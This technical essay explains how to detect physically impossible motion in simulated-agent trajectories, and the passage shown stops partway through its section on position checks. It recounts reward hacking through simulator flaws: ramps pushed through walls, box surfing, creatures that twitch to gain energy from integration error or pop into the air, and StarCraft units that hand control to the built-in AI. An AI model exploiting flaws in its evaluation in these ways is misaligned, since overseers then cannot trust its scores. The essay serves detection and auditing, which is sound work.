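# Detecting physically impossible positions and velocities in the trajectories of simulated agents

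## What counts as a physically impossible state

In a simulated game of hide-and-seek, agents learned to push a ramp into a corner of the arena at an angle that sent it through the wall and out of play. A real ramp would have jammed against the wall.

The hide-and-seek game ran in a physics simulator, a program that computes how bodies move, collide and come to rest. Researchers train and test robot controllers in simulators largely because simulated physics often runs much faster than real time. The computed motion is an approximation that is good for most of what bodies do but poor in some situations, and the agents found several of these. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) retells the ramp story among 26 cases of learning systems that surprised the people who built them. When a body passes through a wall, leaves the arena or gains speed without a motor or a fall, the evidence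 is in the episode's trajectory, the step-by-step record of its states. Interpreting that evidence takes some knowledge of how a simulator produces motion.

### How a simulator moves a body

The simulator's state at any moment consists of the positions *q* of all joints and loose objects, and their velocities *v*. The policy, usually a trained neural network, reads some or all of the state and chooses the agent's action, such as a target angle for each joint. Simulated motors, called actuators, convert the action into forces. A collision detector compares the shapes of the bodies, lists the pairs that touch or overlap, and measures the depth of each overlap, called the penetration depth. The contact solver uses this list to compute the forces that push those bodies apart.

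MuJoCo's *Computation*, the chapter on the mathematics of a physics engine common in robotics research, puts all of this into one equation:

$$M\dot{v} + c = \tau + J^{T} f$$

Here *M* is the inertia of the whole system and $\dot{v}$ is its acceleration. The term *c* combines gravity with the Coriolis and centrifugal effects, τ includes the forces from motors, springs and anything the user applies, and *f* contains the contact forces, which $J^{T}$ converts into forces on the joints. Solving for $\dot{v}$ gives the acceleration at one instant. The integrator then advances the state by a short time *h*. The simplest integrator, Euler's, uses the velocity and acceleration from the start of the step, so the new velocity is $v + h\dot{v}$ and the new position is $q + hv$. MuJoCo's step function computes the accelerations first and then advances the state.

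One such advance is a physics step. In *When the Simulator Fails, Not the Policy*, Zhou, Wu and colleagues (2026) audited five robot benchmarks and reported a step of 4 ms for RoboTwin and 2 ms for LIBERO and RoboCasa. Each policy action spans tens of steps. In these benchmarks, a script determines the score at the end by checking whether the object has reached its goal, while a walking task usually rewards forward speed.

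Physics engines approximate at every stage. Unless the engine also checks the path between steps, a fast body can be on one side of a thin wall at one step and on the other side at the next. The integrator uses the acceleration from the start of a step for the whole step, although it is correct only at the start. Contact with friction is also hard to compute. MuJoCo's developers point out that the standard formulation is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every case efficiently, and they complain that many popular engines use "poorly-documented shortcuts". They are criticizing competitors, but such shortcuts do explain why two engines can produce different results for the same collision.

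### Impossible under which physics

A state is physically impossible when its positions, its velocities, or the change from the previous state could not occur under the simulator's stated physics and parameters. A puck that glides forever over ground that the designer declared frictionless is therefore moving correctly. RoboTwin gives its can a mass of 10 g, and a can that light will skitter away when nudged. If this is unrealistic, the mass is a bad parameter and worth fixing, but the engine has computed the right motion for a 10 g can.

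Overlap between solid bodies is hard to classify. PhysX, the engine under RoboTwin, treats contact as a hard constraint and pushes overlapping bodies apart within the step. MuJoCo treats contact as soft, so bodies sink into each other a little and the contact force separates them over several steps. Its developers justify this by pointing out that all physical materials deform. A cup resting a fraction of a millimetre deep in a MuJoCo table is therefore consistent with the contact model, but a depth of two centimetres is not if the table represents wood. A person has to choose a tolerance between these depths based on what the scene represents.

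Often each state is possible on its own, and only the change from one to the next is impossible. The ramp's positions inside and later outside the arena were both legal, but its passage between them broke a rule. Similarly, a can could move at 22 m/s, but in one episode that Zhou and colleagues traced, it had been moving at 0.2 m/s a step earlier and no part of the robot was touching it.

### Unintended motion and rare motion

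Much behaviour that looks like cheating is physically possible under this definition. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) uses its title phrase for behaviour that meets the literal objective but misses the intended outcome, and includes the exploitation of simulator bugs as one class. Because the term depends on what the designer wanted, it covers both physically possible and physically impossible motion.

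Karl Sims's virtual creatures of 1994 moved in physically possible ways. Sims evolved bodies of connected blocks together with the networks that controlled them. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) reports that when he first selected for locomotion on land, fitness was a creature's average ground velocity over a lifetime of ten simulated seconds. Sims hoped for limbs or snake-like crawling, but the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and to fall over. Some also somersaulted, which kept their horizontal speed up for longer.

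Such a fall obeys conservation of energy. If the centre of mass drops by a height Δz while the motors do nothing, it can reach a speed of at most √(2*g*Δz), or about 4.4 m/s for a drop of one metre. A real tower of blocks would fall the same way. The remedy therefore left the physics unchanged. Each simulation began with a period in which the creature could release the potential energy of its initial stance, and motion counted only after that period.

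The humanoid that slid on its hips needs more care. In *Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (2023), Batra and colleagues trained simulated walkers in the Brax physics engine. They wanted a collection of good gaits that differ from one another, and they sorted the gaits by foot contact, the share of the trajectory during which each foot touches the ground. The humanoid task normally ends an episode once the torso sinks below a set height. This saves computing time and keeps the thrashing after a fall from distorting the credit given to the good steps before it.

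Batra and colleagues told Dharna and colleagues that they removed this cutoff to see what would happen. They had assumed that zero foot contact was impossible, since a walker has to step on something. The humanoid immediately fell over and learned to propel itself with its hips, torso and hands in the air, with contact near zero for each foot.

Dharna and colleagues describe this case, like hide-and-seek, as an agent exploiting bugs in a hand-written physics engine, but their account of it doesn't establish that. They describe researchers removing a rule and the agent using a gait that the rule had excluded. They report no force, speed or overlap that Brax should not have produced, and people can also scoot across a floor on their hips. Perhaps the friction was too low, or a contact error pushed the hips forward. A state check, which tests the recorded positions, velocities and forces, could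 show whether the engine made an error. Without one, it is safer to call the gait unintended than physically impossible.

A detector that looks for outliers will also flag episodes that are unusual but physically possible. Zhou and colleagues give the example of a robot whose base pushes a basket with bread inside it across the floor. The bread suddenly moves fast right after a contact, but its motion is possible. The same is true of an object that drops into a bin. Their detector therefore compares an object's speed with the speed of whatever carried it, and with the free-fall speed for the height it dropped. The bread passes because the basket's speed accounts for its own. How often a motion occurs doesn't determine whether it is possible, so even an event that recurs in every episode can be impossible.

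### Two kinds of boundary

"Simulation boundary" can mean the edge of the space in which an agent should stay. In hide-and-seek, OpenAI penalised agents that went too far outside the play area. Dharna and colleagues report that an early version had no edge, and the hiders picked up a wall and ran backwards forever, out of sight behind it. This broke no physical law, because nothing blocked their way. Crossing a boundary is physically impossible only if the boundary is a solid wall. An agent that crosses an open line on the floor violates at most a rule of the task.

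The phrase can also mean the edge of the range in which the numerics are valid: the speeds, forces, stiffnesses and step lengths for which the integrator's formula stays close to the motion it approximates. This edge has no location. MuJoCo's documentation contains a small example that one can work out by hand. Some actuators respond to a command *u* with a lag, so their activation *w* drifts towards *u* with a time constant *T*. Under Euler's formula,

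$$w_{i+1} = w_i + \frac{h}{T}\,(u - w_i), \qquad\text{so}\qquad w_{i+1} - u = \left(1 - \frac{h}{T}\right)(w_i - u).$$

With a step *h* of 4 ms and a time constant *T* of 20 ms, the gap between activation and command shrinks to 80% of its size at every step, much as it would in a real lag. With a time constant of 1 ms, each step multiplies the gap by −3, so a gap of 1 becomes −3, then 9, then −27, even though the command never changed. The actuator's force grows too, unless some limit clamps it. According to the documentation, the activation diverges when *T* < *h*. By the algebra, it starts to overshoot there but grows without bound only when *T* < *h*/2. MuJoCo also offers the exact solution of the lag, whose multiplier $e^{-h/T}$ stays between 0 and 1 for any positive time constant.

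A simulation gives no warning when it enters a physically impossible state, and the program keeps returning numbers. Lehman and colleagues describe evolved swimmers that twitched fast enough for integration errors to propel them.

### Exploit or artifact

A trajectory can show that a motion broke a physical law without showing the cause. A sudden jump in speed at a contact may come from a policy that has learned to jam two corners together, or from something unrelated to the policy. In existing benchmarks, Zhou and colleagues found a collision routine that reported deep overlaps between bodies that were not touching, and objects that began the episode inside their support. They also found benchmark code that changes a door's joint between two physics steps, which a careless reader of the log could mistake for a jump in the physics.

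A simulator exploit is behaviour that an optimiser has learned because a flaw or limit of the simulator makes it score well. Zhou and colleagues use "contact artifact" for motion that starts at a contact and that neither the robot's push nor gravity explains, whether or not it improves a score. A contact artifact that a policy has learned to trigger is also a simulator exploit.

Calling a behaviour an exploit means claiming that a flaw caused the agent to learn it, and two observations would support that claim. The flaw has to raise the score, which one can test by repairing it and running the policy again. The behaviour also has to become more frequent as training proceeds. *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues, 2019) describes box surfing in hide-and-seek, in which seekers ride a box into the hiders' fort. Box surfing meets both conditions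 because it helped seekers find hiders and emerged only late in training.

The number of artifacts per relevant contact is more informative than their raw frequency. An unskilled policy never gets the can to the basket, so the can never shoots out of the basket. As the policy improves, these contacts become more common, and so do contact artifacts, even if the policy isn't exploiting them.

The objects thrown out of containers in RoboTwin appear to be only artifacts when judged by task scores, since an optimiser would have little reason to seek out such events. Zhou and colleagues ran LingBot-VA, a model that predicts future video along with its actions, on five tasks that place an object in a container. The model succeeded in 19 of the 59 episodes with an artifact (32%), compared with 98% of the episodes without one.

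Artifacts also occur in RoboTwin's scripted demonstrations, which involve no learning. On the task of placing a can in a basket, the benchmark skipped 22 scenes because its own demonstration had failed, and 16 of those failures contained an artifact. Because this sample includes only failed demonstrations, the share does not estimate how often artifacts occur overall. A policy trained by trial and error could still learn to exploit the same flaw if it were rewarded for, say, how far the can travels.

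### What the log has to hold

How much of this anyone can find out afterwards depends on what the simulator wrote down.

| Kind of check | What the log must hold | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Positions only | Pose of every body, with the shapes and the limits of the arena | Every physics step for jumps and passages through walls; a slower rate can suffice for a body that leaves and stays out |
| Velocities and energy | The above, plus velocities, masses and inertias | Every physics step |
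| Contacts and actuator forces | The above, plus touching pairs, impulses, penetration depths, motor commands and forces, external forces, and any state that outside code writes | Every physics step, with outside writes logged between steps |

How often a log records positions matters as much as what it records. Suppose one action lasts 100 ms, and a body moves at 22 m/s for a single 4 ms step before something stops it. The body travels 8.8 cm, so a log with one position per action gives an average speed of 0.88 m/s, which looks normal. Video has the same weakness. The artifacts that Zhou and colleagues describe fall between two camera frames, so the viewer sees an object flying but not what launched it.

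If the log includes forces, one can put the recorded values into the equation of motion to compute the force that the observed acceleration required, τ = *M*$\dot{v}$ + *c* − $J^{T}f$, and compare it with the logged force. A difference larger than the integrator's normal error points to a numerical failure or to code that moved the body directly. This test misses false contacts reported by the collision detector, because *f* includes the solver's response to them and the equation still balances. Detecting them requires the penetration depths and the shapes of the bodies, from which one can measure independently whether the bodies touched.

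Full recording is slow: SimuGuard, the auditing tool of Zhou and colleagues, adds 7.5 to 11.6 ms to every physics step in RoboTwin's simulator. That seems tolerable for an audit of hundreds of episodes but hard to justify for a training run of billions of steps. If the simulator can repeat an episode exactly, a faster approach would be to store each episode's random seed, motor commands and any outside writes, and regenerate the full log only for suspicious episodes.

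## How agents get impossible motion out of a simulator

An optimiser can exploit a simulator's errors without access to its code. It varies a body or a policy and keeps or reinforces the variations that score well, whether the score came from skilful walking or from a fault in the collision routine. It makes so many attempts that even rare faults occur. In OpenAI's hide-and-seek, seekers learned to surf on boxes only after 380 million episodes. In a run that long, a glitch that occurs once in ten million episodes will occur about 38 times, and if it raises the reward, training makes it a little more likely each time.

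The documented cases involve the integrator, the treatment of contact, the forces agents may apply, and the limits of the arena or of the agents' control. Most of them are anecdotes. Lehman and colleagues, who include Sims, selected theirs from 90 submissions by researchers in the field, but the stories about Sims's creatures contain no step lengths, speeds or forces. Arithmetic can show how large each kind of error gets, but it can't reconstruct what a particular creature did.

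### Energy from the integrator

Consider a limb on a springy joint without friction. If *x* is its displacement from rest, its acceleration is −ω²*x*, where the angular frequency ω determines how fast it swings. At ω = 20 radians per second, it swings back and forth about three times a second. For this limb, Euler's formula, also called explicit Euler, becomes:

$$x_{n+1} = x_n + h v_n, \qquad v_{n+1} = v_n - h\omega^2 x_n$$

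Per unit of mass, the limb's energy is $E = \tfrac12 (v^2 + \omega^2 x^2)$. When one inserts the new values, the terms containing the product *xv* cancel, which leaves

$$E_{n+1} = \left(1 + \omega^2 h^2\right) E_n.$$

The limb's energy grows at every step, however short, even though nothing outside does any work on it. With ω = 20 rad/s and *h* = 10 ms, the energy grows by 4% per step. After one second, or 100 steps, the limb has about 50 times its initial energy, and its top speed is about seven times as high.

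The error depends on frequency even more than on step length. As long as ω*h* is small, the energy grows by a factor of about $e^{\omega^2 h t}$ over a time *t*, so the exponent is proportional to the step length and to the square of the frequency. With the same 10 ms step, a limb oscillating at 2 rad/s gains 4% in energy in one second, while the energy of a limb at 40 rad/s grows 2.8 million times. If extra energy raises the score, selection will favour bodies that make rapid, twitching movements.

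Friction can hide the error. Suppose the joint also slows the limb with an acceleration of −γ*v*. As long as the limb still swings, the average factor per step becomes 1 − γ*h* + ω²*h*². At 20 rad/s and 10 ms, a damping rate γ of 4 per second makes the two extra terms cancel. A real limb with this damping would lose 98% of its energy within a second, but the simulated one keeps swinging just as far. Its speed never jumps, and its gait looks steady and normal in the log.

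In the classic case, Sims selected simulated creatures for how well they swam, and his simulator at first used the simple Euler method. According to Lehman and colleagues, this method worked well for typical motion, but errors could accumulate in faster motion, and some creatures swam at unrealistic speeds by quickly twitching small body parts.

The growth with frequency explains why the twitching had to be quick, and drag might explain why the parts were small. In Sims's simulated water, the drag on each exposed surface is proportional to its area *A* and its speed. For a part of mass *m* and a drag coefficient *c*, Euler's formula multiplies the velocity by 1 − *hcA*/*m* at every step, the same form as for the lagging actuator. When *hcA*/*m* exceeds 1, drag therefore reverses the part's motion, which real drag never does, and above 2 the part also speeds up at every step. Area shrinks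 with the square of a part's size and mass with the cube, so *A*/*m* doubles when the size halves, and the smallest parts cross these thresholds first. The drag explanation is a conjecture, since Lehman and colleagues mention only integration errors in general.

Lehman and colleagues don't report how Sims noticed the problem either. His web page about the project, *Evolved Virtual Creatures*, offers a video of outtakes that show "unexpected methods of cheating", so he probably found some of them by watching the animations. On the repair, Lehman and colleagues say only that the exploits were patched. Sims's finished simulator of 1994 used a Runge-Kutta-Fehlberg method, which evaluates the forces several times per step, estimates its own error and adjusts the step size accordingly. Adopting this method was presumably all or part of the repair. The simulator typically took between one and five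 steps per frame of 1/30 second, so a step could last up to 33 ms. With explicit Euler, steps of that length would multiply the energy of the limb at 20 rad/s by about 60,000 in a second.

The growth in the frictionless example also stops, with much less computation, if the integrator computes the new velocity first and then uses it to update the position. The energy then wobbles around its starting value as long as ω*h* stays below 2.

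### Speed from contact

If the engine checks for collisions only once per physics step of duration *h*, a point moving at speed *v* travels *vh* between checks and can skip a wall of thickness *w* if *vh* > *w*. For a 2 cm wall and a 4 ms step, this can happen at speeds above 5 m/s.

Above the limit, whether an agent gets through the wall depends on where its last step before the wall falls. At 10 m/s the recorded positions are 4 cm apart, so half of all crossings leave no position inside the wall. An agent that benefits from getting out can try again if it fails.

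Collision checks are less likely to miss a body with some width. To get past the 2 cm wall without overlapping it at any step, a ball with a radius of 5 cm must travel 12 cm in one step, which takes 30 m/s. But many contact solvers push an overlapping body out by the shortest route, so once the ball's centre has passed the middle of the wall, the solver pushes the ball out on the far side. The ball needs to travel only 6 cm in one step for that, which takes 15 m/s.

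Depenetration, the removal of an overlap, can also create speed where there was none. If the engine removes an overlap of depth *d* within one step and leaves the body with the velocity of that correction, the body moves away at

$$v = \frac{d}{h}.$$

Pushing a body out of a 1 cm overlap in 4 ms gives it a speed of 2.5 m/s, fast enough to rise 32 cm. The height grows with the square of the overlap's depth, so a 2 cm overlap could throw the same body up by 1.27 m.

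| Physics step | Energy of a frictionless 20 rad/s limb after 1 s under explicit Euler | Speed above which a point can skip a 2 cm wall | Speed from removing a 1 cm overlap in one step | Height reached at that speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 ms | 2.2 times the original | 10 m/s | 5 m/s | 127 cm |
| 4 ms | 4.9 times | 5 m/s | 2.5 m/s | 32 cm |
| 5 ms | 7.3 times | 4 m/s | 2 m/s | 20 cm |
| 10 ms | 50 times | 2 m/s | 1 m/s | 5 cm |

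A shorter step reduces the integrator's error and makes bodies less likely to pass through thin walls, but it also makes a body leave a given overlap faster. This does no harm in an ordinary collision, because the overlap shrinks along with the step. A body arriving at speed *u* can get at most *uh* deep in one step of length *h*, and removing that depth in one step sends it back at no more than *u*, the speed it would have after a perfectly elastic bounce.

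A simulator can give overlapping bodies impossible speeds when it pushes them apart. Two bodies may overlap when the episode starts, a motor may press two parts into each other, or the collision detector may report a false overlap depth. Engines can reduce the problem by capping the depenetration speed, or by spreading the correction over several steps, as MuJoCo does.

Lehman and colleagues report that when Sims selected simulated creatures for jumping, some triggered an error in the collision code by touching the corners of two of their own body parts together in a certain way. The error "popped" them into the air. The obvious sign was a jump that their muscles could not have produced.

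Contact between parts of a creature's body should never lift it by itself. The parts push on each other with equal and opposite forces, which cancel for the creature as a whole and don't change the motion of its centre of mass. One possible explanation is that the collision code computed forces that did not cancel, so the creature gained momentum from nothing. The other is that the forces cancelled but drove the parts apart far too hard, and the lower part then kicked against the ground. In that case the creature gained energy from nothing, but its momentum came properly from the ground. The anecdote fits both explanations, and telling them apart would have required a log of the contact forces.

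Sims patched this error too. His finished simulator shortened a time step whenever a new overlap exceeded a tolerance. Random mutation also easily produces creatures whose parts overlap from the start. Before scoring these creatures, Sims ran a short simulation to push the parts apart, and he discarded the creatures whose parts still overlapped.

Cheney and colleagues later evolved the body shapes of robots made of soft cells in a simulator whose time step depended on the robot's body. To save computing time, the simulator took longer steps for bodies it estimated to be more stable, which were those with fewer cells. The robots evolved to have only a few cells. During the long steps, their bottom cells sank into the ground before the engine detected a collision, and the upward force that corrected the overlap made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the floor.

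It is easy to see why the long step paid if one treats the ground as a spring of stiffness *k*. A cell of mass *m* that reaches the surface at downward speed *u* can be *uh* deep one step later. The spring then pushes with a force *kuh*. If this force acts for a whole step, the cell's upward speed becomes

$$\left(\frac{kh^2}{m} - 1\right) u.$$

At *kh*²/*m* = 3, the cell rebounds at twice the speed at which it came down, with four times the kinetic energy. Doubling the time step *h* quadruples *kh*²/*m*. Gravity and the neighbouring cells also affect the rebound, but they don't change how strongly it depends on *h*.

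Lehman and colleagues report that the team responded by increasing the damping at ground contact, raising the minimum size of a creature, and adjusting the step calculation to reduce ground penetration. The minimum size alone would have blocked the route that evolution had found. The other two changes matter more because they address the energy gain itself, which other bodies could have reached in other ways.

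In the video game *NERO*, released in 2005, players train robots whose controllers evolve during play, and they place walls so that the robots learn to walk around obstacles. During development, the robots consistently evolved a wiggle that carried them up the walls and over the top. The developers traced this to a little-known bug in the Torque game engine and closed the loophole, after which the robots learned to go around. Lehman and colleagues don't identify the bug, so it could be in the contact code or in the way the engine moves its characters, but the climb would be obvious from recorded heights.

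### Pushing without a foothold

Box surfing can occur without a numerical error or an overlap. A person who stands on a crate can't drag it steadily across the floor by pulling on it. The person's hands pull the crate forward, but their feet push it backward equally hard. These forces cancel, so only friction with the floor can move the person and crate together. At best, the person can make the crate inch forward with sudden jerks.

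The hide-and-seek agents have no such difficulty. As *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* explains, they are spheres without legs, and their movement action sets a horizontal force on their own body. On the floor, this is a convenient stand-in for walking. But the force is also available when the agent is standing on something or is in the air, and nothing receives the opposite push. A second action, grabbing, binds the agent to a nearby object. An agent of mass $m_a$ that grabs the box of mass $m_b$ beneath it and pushes with a force *F* against the floor's friction *R* therefore accelerates the pair at

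$$a = \frac{F - R}{m_a + m_b}.$$

For a person on a crate, this equation would have no *F* term. In the game, the pair gains momentum that no other body loses.

The seekers received +1 at every time step in which they could see a hider, and −1 when all hiders were hidden. By that stage of training, the hiders were dragging the ramps to the edge of the play area, far from their fort, and locking them there. The seekers learned to bring a box to a locked ramp, use the ramp to climb onto the box, ride the box to the fort and jump in.

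Box surfing surprised Baker and colleagues, who had expected the defence against ramps to be the last stage of the game. Their routine statistics would barely have revealed it. They tracked how far boxes moved, and surfing increased that distance only slightly during the main phase.

Baker and colleagues do not report fixing the exploit, but the hiders learned to counter it by locking every box before building their fort. This did not fully work, since the hiders' reward continued to fall. The researchers suspect that teams of one or two hiders often ran out of time. Teams of two locked 25% more boxes than a single hider, and teams of three locked 36% more. An opponent that learns to block an exploit can make it rarer, but the seekers can still use the force whenever a box stays unlocked.

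Baker and colleagues' explanation of box surfing points to the design of the agents' actions, although Dharna and colleagues call it a bug in the physics simulator. MuJoCo received an external force and computed the right acceleration for it, so the equation of motion balances at every time step. Neither a shorter step nor a better contact solver would have stopped the surfing. The motion is impossible only for the kind of agent the game was meant to represent, one that moves by pushing against the ground. Disabling the force whenever the agent isn't touching the floor would enforce this limit, but the agent would lose some ability to steer in mid-air.

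Whether to count a behaviour like box surfing as a strategy or an exploit is partly a matter of taste. Baker and colleagues present it as one of six stages of emergent strategy, which are the main result of their paper. They also list it among the inaccuracies that agents exploited, and call for research on environments without such unwanted behaviour. Both descriptions are fair, since the seekers coordinated a long sequence of actions to get into the fort, but the last part worked only because the simulator let them propel themselves without pushing against anything.

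### Limits of the arena and of control

Every simulated world has edges, and designers often give less thought to what happens beyond them than to what happens inside. Number formats have limits too. Lehman and colleagues describe an evolved aircraft brake that benefited when a force became too large for the computer to store.

In hide-and-seek, the hiders were rewarded for staying out of sight, so getting far away worked as well as building a fort. The seekers stood still for the first 96 of an episode's 240 time steps (40%), which gave the hiders a head start that an equally fast seeker could never make up. On the unbounded floor, the hiders could therefore earn reward by running away behind a wall.

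Accounts disagree on how often the hiders ran off with a box. Dharna and colleagues write that the hiders would always win. Packt Hub, a technology news site, reported at the time of OpenAI's 2019 release that hiders did this "in rare cases" when nothing penalised them for leaving. Packt Hub's account is probably the better guide to the frequency because it was written closer to the event.

Baker and colleagues' experiments suggest that the setting made a large difference to how many stages emerged. With no walls and one agent per team, training stalled after two stages, and in most of these versions the hiders ran away behind boxes, using them as movable shields. Four stages emerged with one to three agents per team and still no walls, and all six emerged with random walls.

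According to Dharna and colleagues, the researchers added walls to stop the endless running, in addition to the penalty for leaving. Baker and colleagues report that the penalty was −10 for an agent that went too far outside an 18-metre square. Whether such a penalty works depends on whether the game applies it once or at every step outside. A hider is 2 points better off for each time step it spends hidden instead of seen, so five such steps would offset a single penalty. A penalty at every step outside would make leaving a loss however long the episode lasted.

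The hiders who pushed ramps through the wall were optimising the same reward. For them, a ramp outside the arena was even better than a locked one, because no seeker could climb it or use it to mount a box. OpenAI attributed the ramps' passage through the wall to MuJoCo's contact physics. Dharna and colleagues inserted a bracketed explanation into OpenAI's text, adding that the hiders pushed the ramp into a corner at just the right angle.

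High speed may not have been necessary. MuJoCo's contacts are soft, so a steady push keeps two bodies overlapping, and a harder push deepens the overlap. The thin edge of a ramp might sink past the middle of a wall this way, and the contact force would then help push it out the other side. OpenAI published no penetration depths that could confirm this.

The published accounts don't mention a repair for the ramps. In a simpler version of the game, which the researchers call the quadrant environment, agents receive a negative reward if they leave the environment or bring an object outside it. This rule would discourage the trick, though Baker and colleagues don't connect it with the ramps. It would change only the reward, so a ramp could still pass through the wall by accident.

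The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge is a benchmark of small StarCraft II battles in which a separate learning agent controls each unit of one army. Jakob Foerster, one of the researchers, told Dharna and colleagues about early experiments in which the agents received no intermediate rewards. The rewards rose, and the team believed that the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the units had run outside the simulator's "field of control". There, the benchmark's software returned control of them to the game's built-in AI, which was competent enough to win.

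Samvelyan and colleagues, who built the benchmark, changed the boundary logic so that the built-in program could no longer take over. Dharna and colleagues point out that the alternative was to penalize agents for triggering the takeover. Changing the logic is more robust because it removes the benefit of triggering the takeover and doesn't depend on setting a large enough penalty.

In this case, the trajectory no longer recorded the learned policy's decisions, although every unit's motion was possible. Each position was on the map and each speed was legal, so a check of positions and speeds would have passed every episode. Detecting the problem requires a log that records which program issued each command. The same applies to robot simulators in which a safety controller or a scripted reset can take over mid-episode.

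### Strange motion in a game of tag

In all of these cases, somebody eventually worked out at least roughly what the agents were exploiting, but often nobody does. Hogg, Hyatt and colleagues (2026), in *An Adversarial Multi-Agent Pursuit Game for Locomotor Agility Pretraining*, trained simulated humanoids to play tag and frequently saw unusual motions. They think some of these motions may win games by exploiting flaws in the simulated contacts and others may simply be clumsy, but they have not yet worked out which are which.

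The MJTag environment runs in a version of MuJoCo with a physics step of 5 ms and a new action every 20 ms. It contains two simulated Unitree G1s, humanoid robots with 29 actuators each. One network learns to play both pursuer and evader against a league of 32 opponents, mostly earlier versions of itself. When the robots come within half a metre of each other, the pursuer gains 5 points and the evader loses 5. The robots also receive a tiny reward for closing or opening the distance and a small penalty at the joint limits. With little other guidance on how to move, they learned to lunge, dodge and dive.

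The arena's edge seems well protected, because leaving the arena ends the episode with a 10-point penalty, twice the penalty for being tagged. An evader therefore can't reduce its loss by running out. Falling carries the same penalty as leaving, and a robot counts as fallen when its torso tilts by more than 70° or its pelvis drops below half a metre. None of these rules concerns contact forces. If an overlap between foot and floor shot an upright robot forwards, the motion would be allowed. A tag would count even if the pursuer were flying over the evader's head, because the environment measures the distance between them only in the horizontal plane.

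The game results can't settle the question. Hogg and colleagues measured progress with Elo ratings, as used in chess, computed only from games between saved versions of the network. The rating rose for about 5,000 training iterations and then stayed near 1,200, although the behaviour kept changing. An exploit that helped one version against another would count as skill, but it would stop affecting their relative ratings once all versions had learned it. All results come from a single training run, so it isn't known whether the same odd motions would appear in another.

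Running the saved policies with a shorter physics step or different contact settings would show which motions stop working. This would be useful but not conclusive evidence, because a policy trained with a 5 ms step may stumble after any change to its physics, even if it never exploited a flaw. The comparison would need a control, such as an equally noticeable change that leaves the contacts alone. It would also need the forces and velocities at each contact, to check whether the robots gained speed that their motors could not have supplied. The code is public, so other researchers could try this.

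## Checking positions

Recorded positions are enough to detect a body that has left the arena, sunk into the floor or passed through a wall. The tests range from a single comparison to a search of the whole map, and the stronger ones require more knowledge of the scene.

| Test | Input | A state fails if | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | The numbers in the state | A value is undefined or beyond a limit | One or two comparisons per number | Errors of ordinary size |
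| Joint limits and containment | Joint ranges, outline of the allowed region | A joint or body is outside | A few comparisons per joint or body | Bodies inside one another, walls inside the region |
| Overlap | Shapes and poses of all bodies | Two solid bodies overlap by more than a tolerance | One distance computation per nearby pair | A body that skips a wall between two steps |
| Swept | Two successive positions, the walls | The line between them crosses a wall | One ray per body and log entry | Moving walls, and detours between two log entries |
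| Reachability | A map of legal routes, the agent's top speed | No legal route is short enough | A search of the map | Legal moves that the map leaves out |

### Finite values and range limits

When a simulation diverges, its numbers can grow too large for the computer to store. They then turn into infinity or NaN ("not a number"), the placeholder for undefined results such as infinity minus infinity. One line of code can check for this, but it is easy to get wrong. NaN is neither greater nor smaller than any number, so a rule that flags values above 100 misses NaN. The safe rule accepts a value only if it lies inside the allowed range.

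MuJoCo runs a check like this automatically. According to MuJoCo's *Simulation*, every physics step starts by checking the positions and velocities, then computes the accelerations and checks those, and then calls the integrator. If any value is "too big or nan", as MuJoCo's *Functions* puts it, the engine resets the simulation. Docs.rs' *mujoco c.rs*, a listing of the engine's constants for Rust programmers, gives a maximum value of 10¹⁰, which is presumably the threshold. A position of 10¹⁰ metres is 26 times as far away as the Moon, and a speed of 10¹⁰ m/s is 33 times the speed of light. The check therefore detects only a complete numerical breakdown and would miss a can flying out of a basket at 22 m/s.

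The reset also overwrites the bad state. It returns every joint and object to the model's reference pose and sets the velocities, controls and simulated clock to zero. MuJoCo checks a new position only at the start of the next step, so a log of every physics step still contains the bad value, but a log with one entry per action may miss it. If a coordinate triples at every step, it grows from 1 m to more than 10¹⁰ m in 21 steps. LIBERO runs 25 physics steps per action, so the simulation could diverge and reset between two log entries. The log would then show only that the robot had jumped to its reference pose and that the clock had gone backwards. Checking the clock is the easiest way to find such resets.

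The jump may even help a policy. If the reference pose is upright, a falling robot that triggers a reset ends up standing again, unless the task's own code ends the episode.

Gymnasium, a widely used collection of training tasks, sets tighter ranges. Its Hopper task rewards a one-legged robot for hopping forward. By default, the robot counts as healthy while its height is above 0.7 m, its torso leans less than 0.2 radians (about 11°), and its other angles and its velocities lie between −100 and 100. The episode ends when the robot becomes unhealthy. If the user switches this rule off, the episode runs for the full 1,000 steps.

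Most of this guard checks for failure at the task rather than for impossible states. The documentation of Gym, Gymnasium's predecessor, notes that a hopper outside the height range has usually fallen, and falling is physically possible. Only the range from −100 to 100 checks for numerical errors, and it doesn't apply to the horizontal position or the height. The height has no upper limit, so a hopper launched upwards at 99 m/s, fast enough to rise 500 m without air resistance, would still count as healthy as long as its torso stayed upright.

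The end of an episode doesn't show which of the three conditions failed, and the reward doesn't reliably show whether any of them did. According to the Farama Foundation's *Gymnasium MuJoCo v5 Environments*, earlier versions gave the reward for being healthy even on steps when the robot was unhealthy. Anyone using these guards as state checks should log each condition separately.

### Joint limits and containment

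A joint-limit check compares each joint angle *q* with the range that the real joint allows:

$$q_{\min} - \varepsilon \;\le\; q \;\le\; q_{\max} + \varepsilon$$

The margin ε is necessary because the simulator enforces joint limits with a force, so a hard landing can push a knee slightly past its limit before the force brings it back. According to MuJoCo's *XML Reference*, the solver handles joint limits along with other constraints, and a single flag turns all of them off. The joint ranges should come from the robot's data sheet, because a check that reads them from the simulator's model can't detect a range that someone entered wrongly there.

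A containment check applies the same idea to a region of space. If the region is convex and has flat sides, each side *i* has an outward direction $n_i$ and a distance $b_i$ from the origin in that direction. A ball of radius *r* at position *p* is entirely inside if $n_i \cdot p + r \le b_i$ for every side. The hide-and-seek reward included a loose test of this kind, a penalty for straying too far outside an 18-metre square.

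A containment check works even when positions are logged infrequently, because many escapes are permanent. A body that falls through the floor keeps falling and is 4.9 m down after one second. But the check can't distinguish an agent that left the region across an open boundary from one that passed through a solid wall. It also misses agents that pass through walls inside the region.

### Overlap with solid bodies

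The signed distance between two shapes is positive when they are apart and negative when they overlap. MuJoCo has a function that computes it. A scene with 100 bodies contains 4,950 pairs, but a rough comparison of positions rules out most of them. The physics engine has already searched for overlaps to compute the contact forces, so reading the penetration depths from its contact list takes the least computation.

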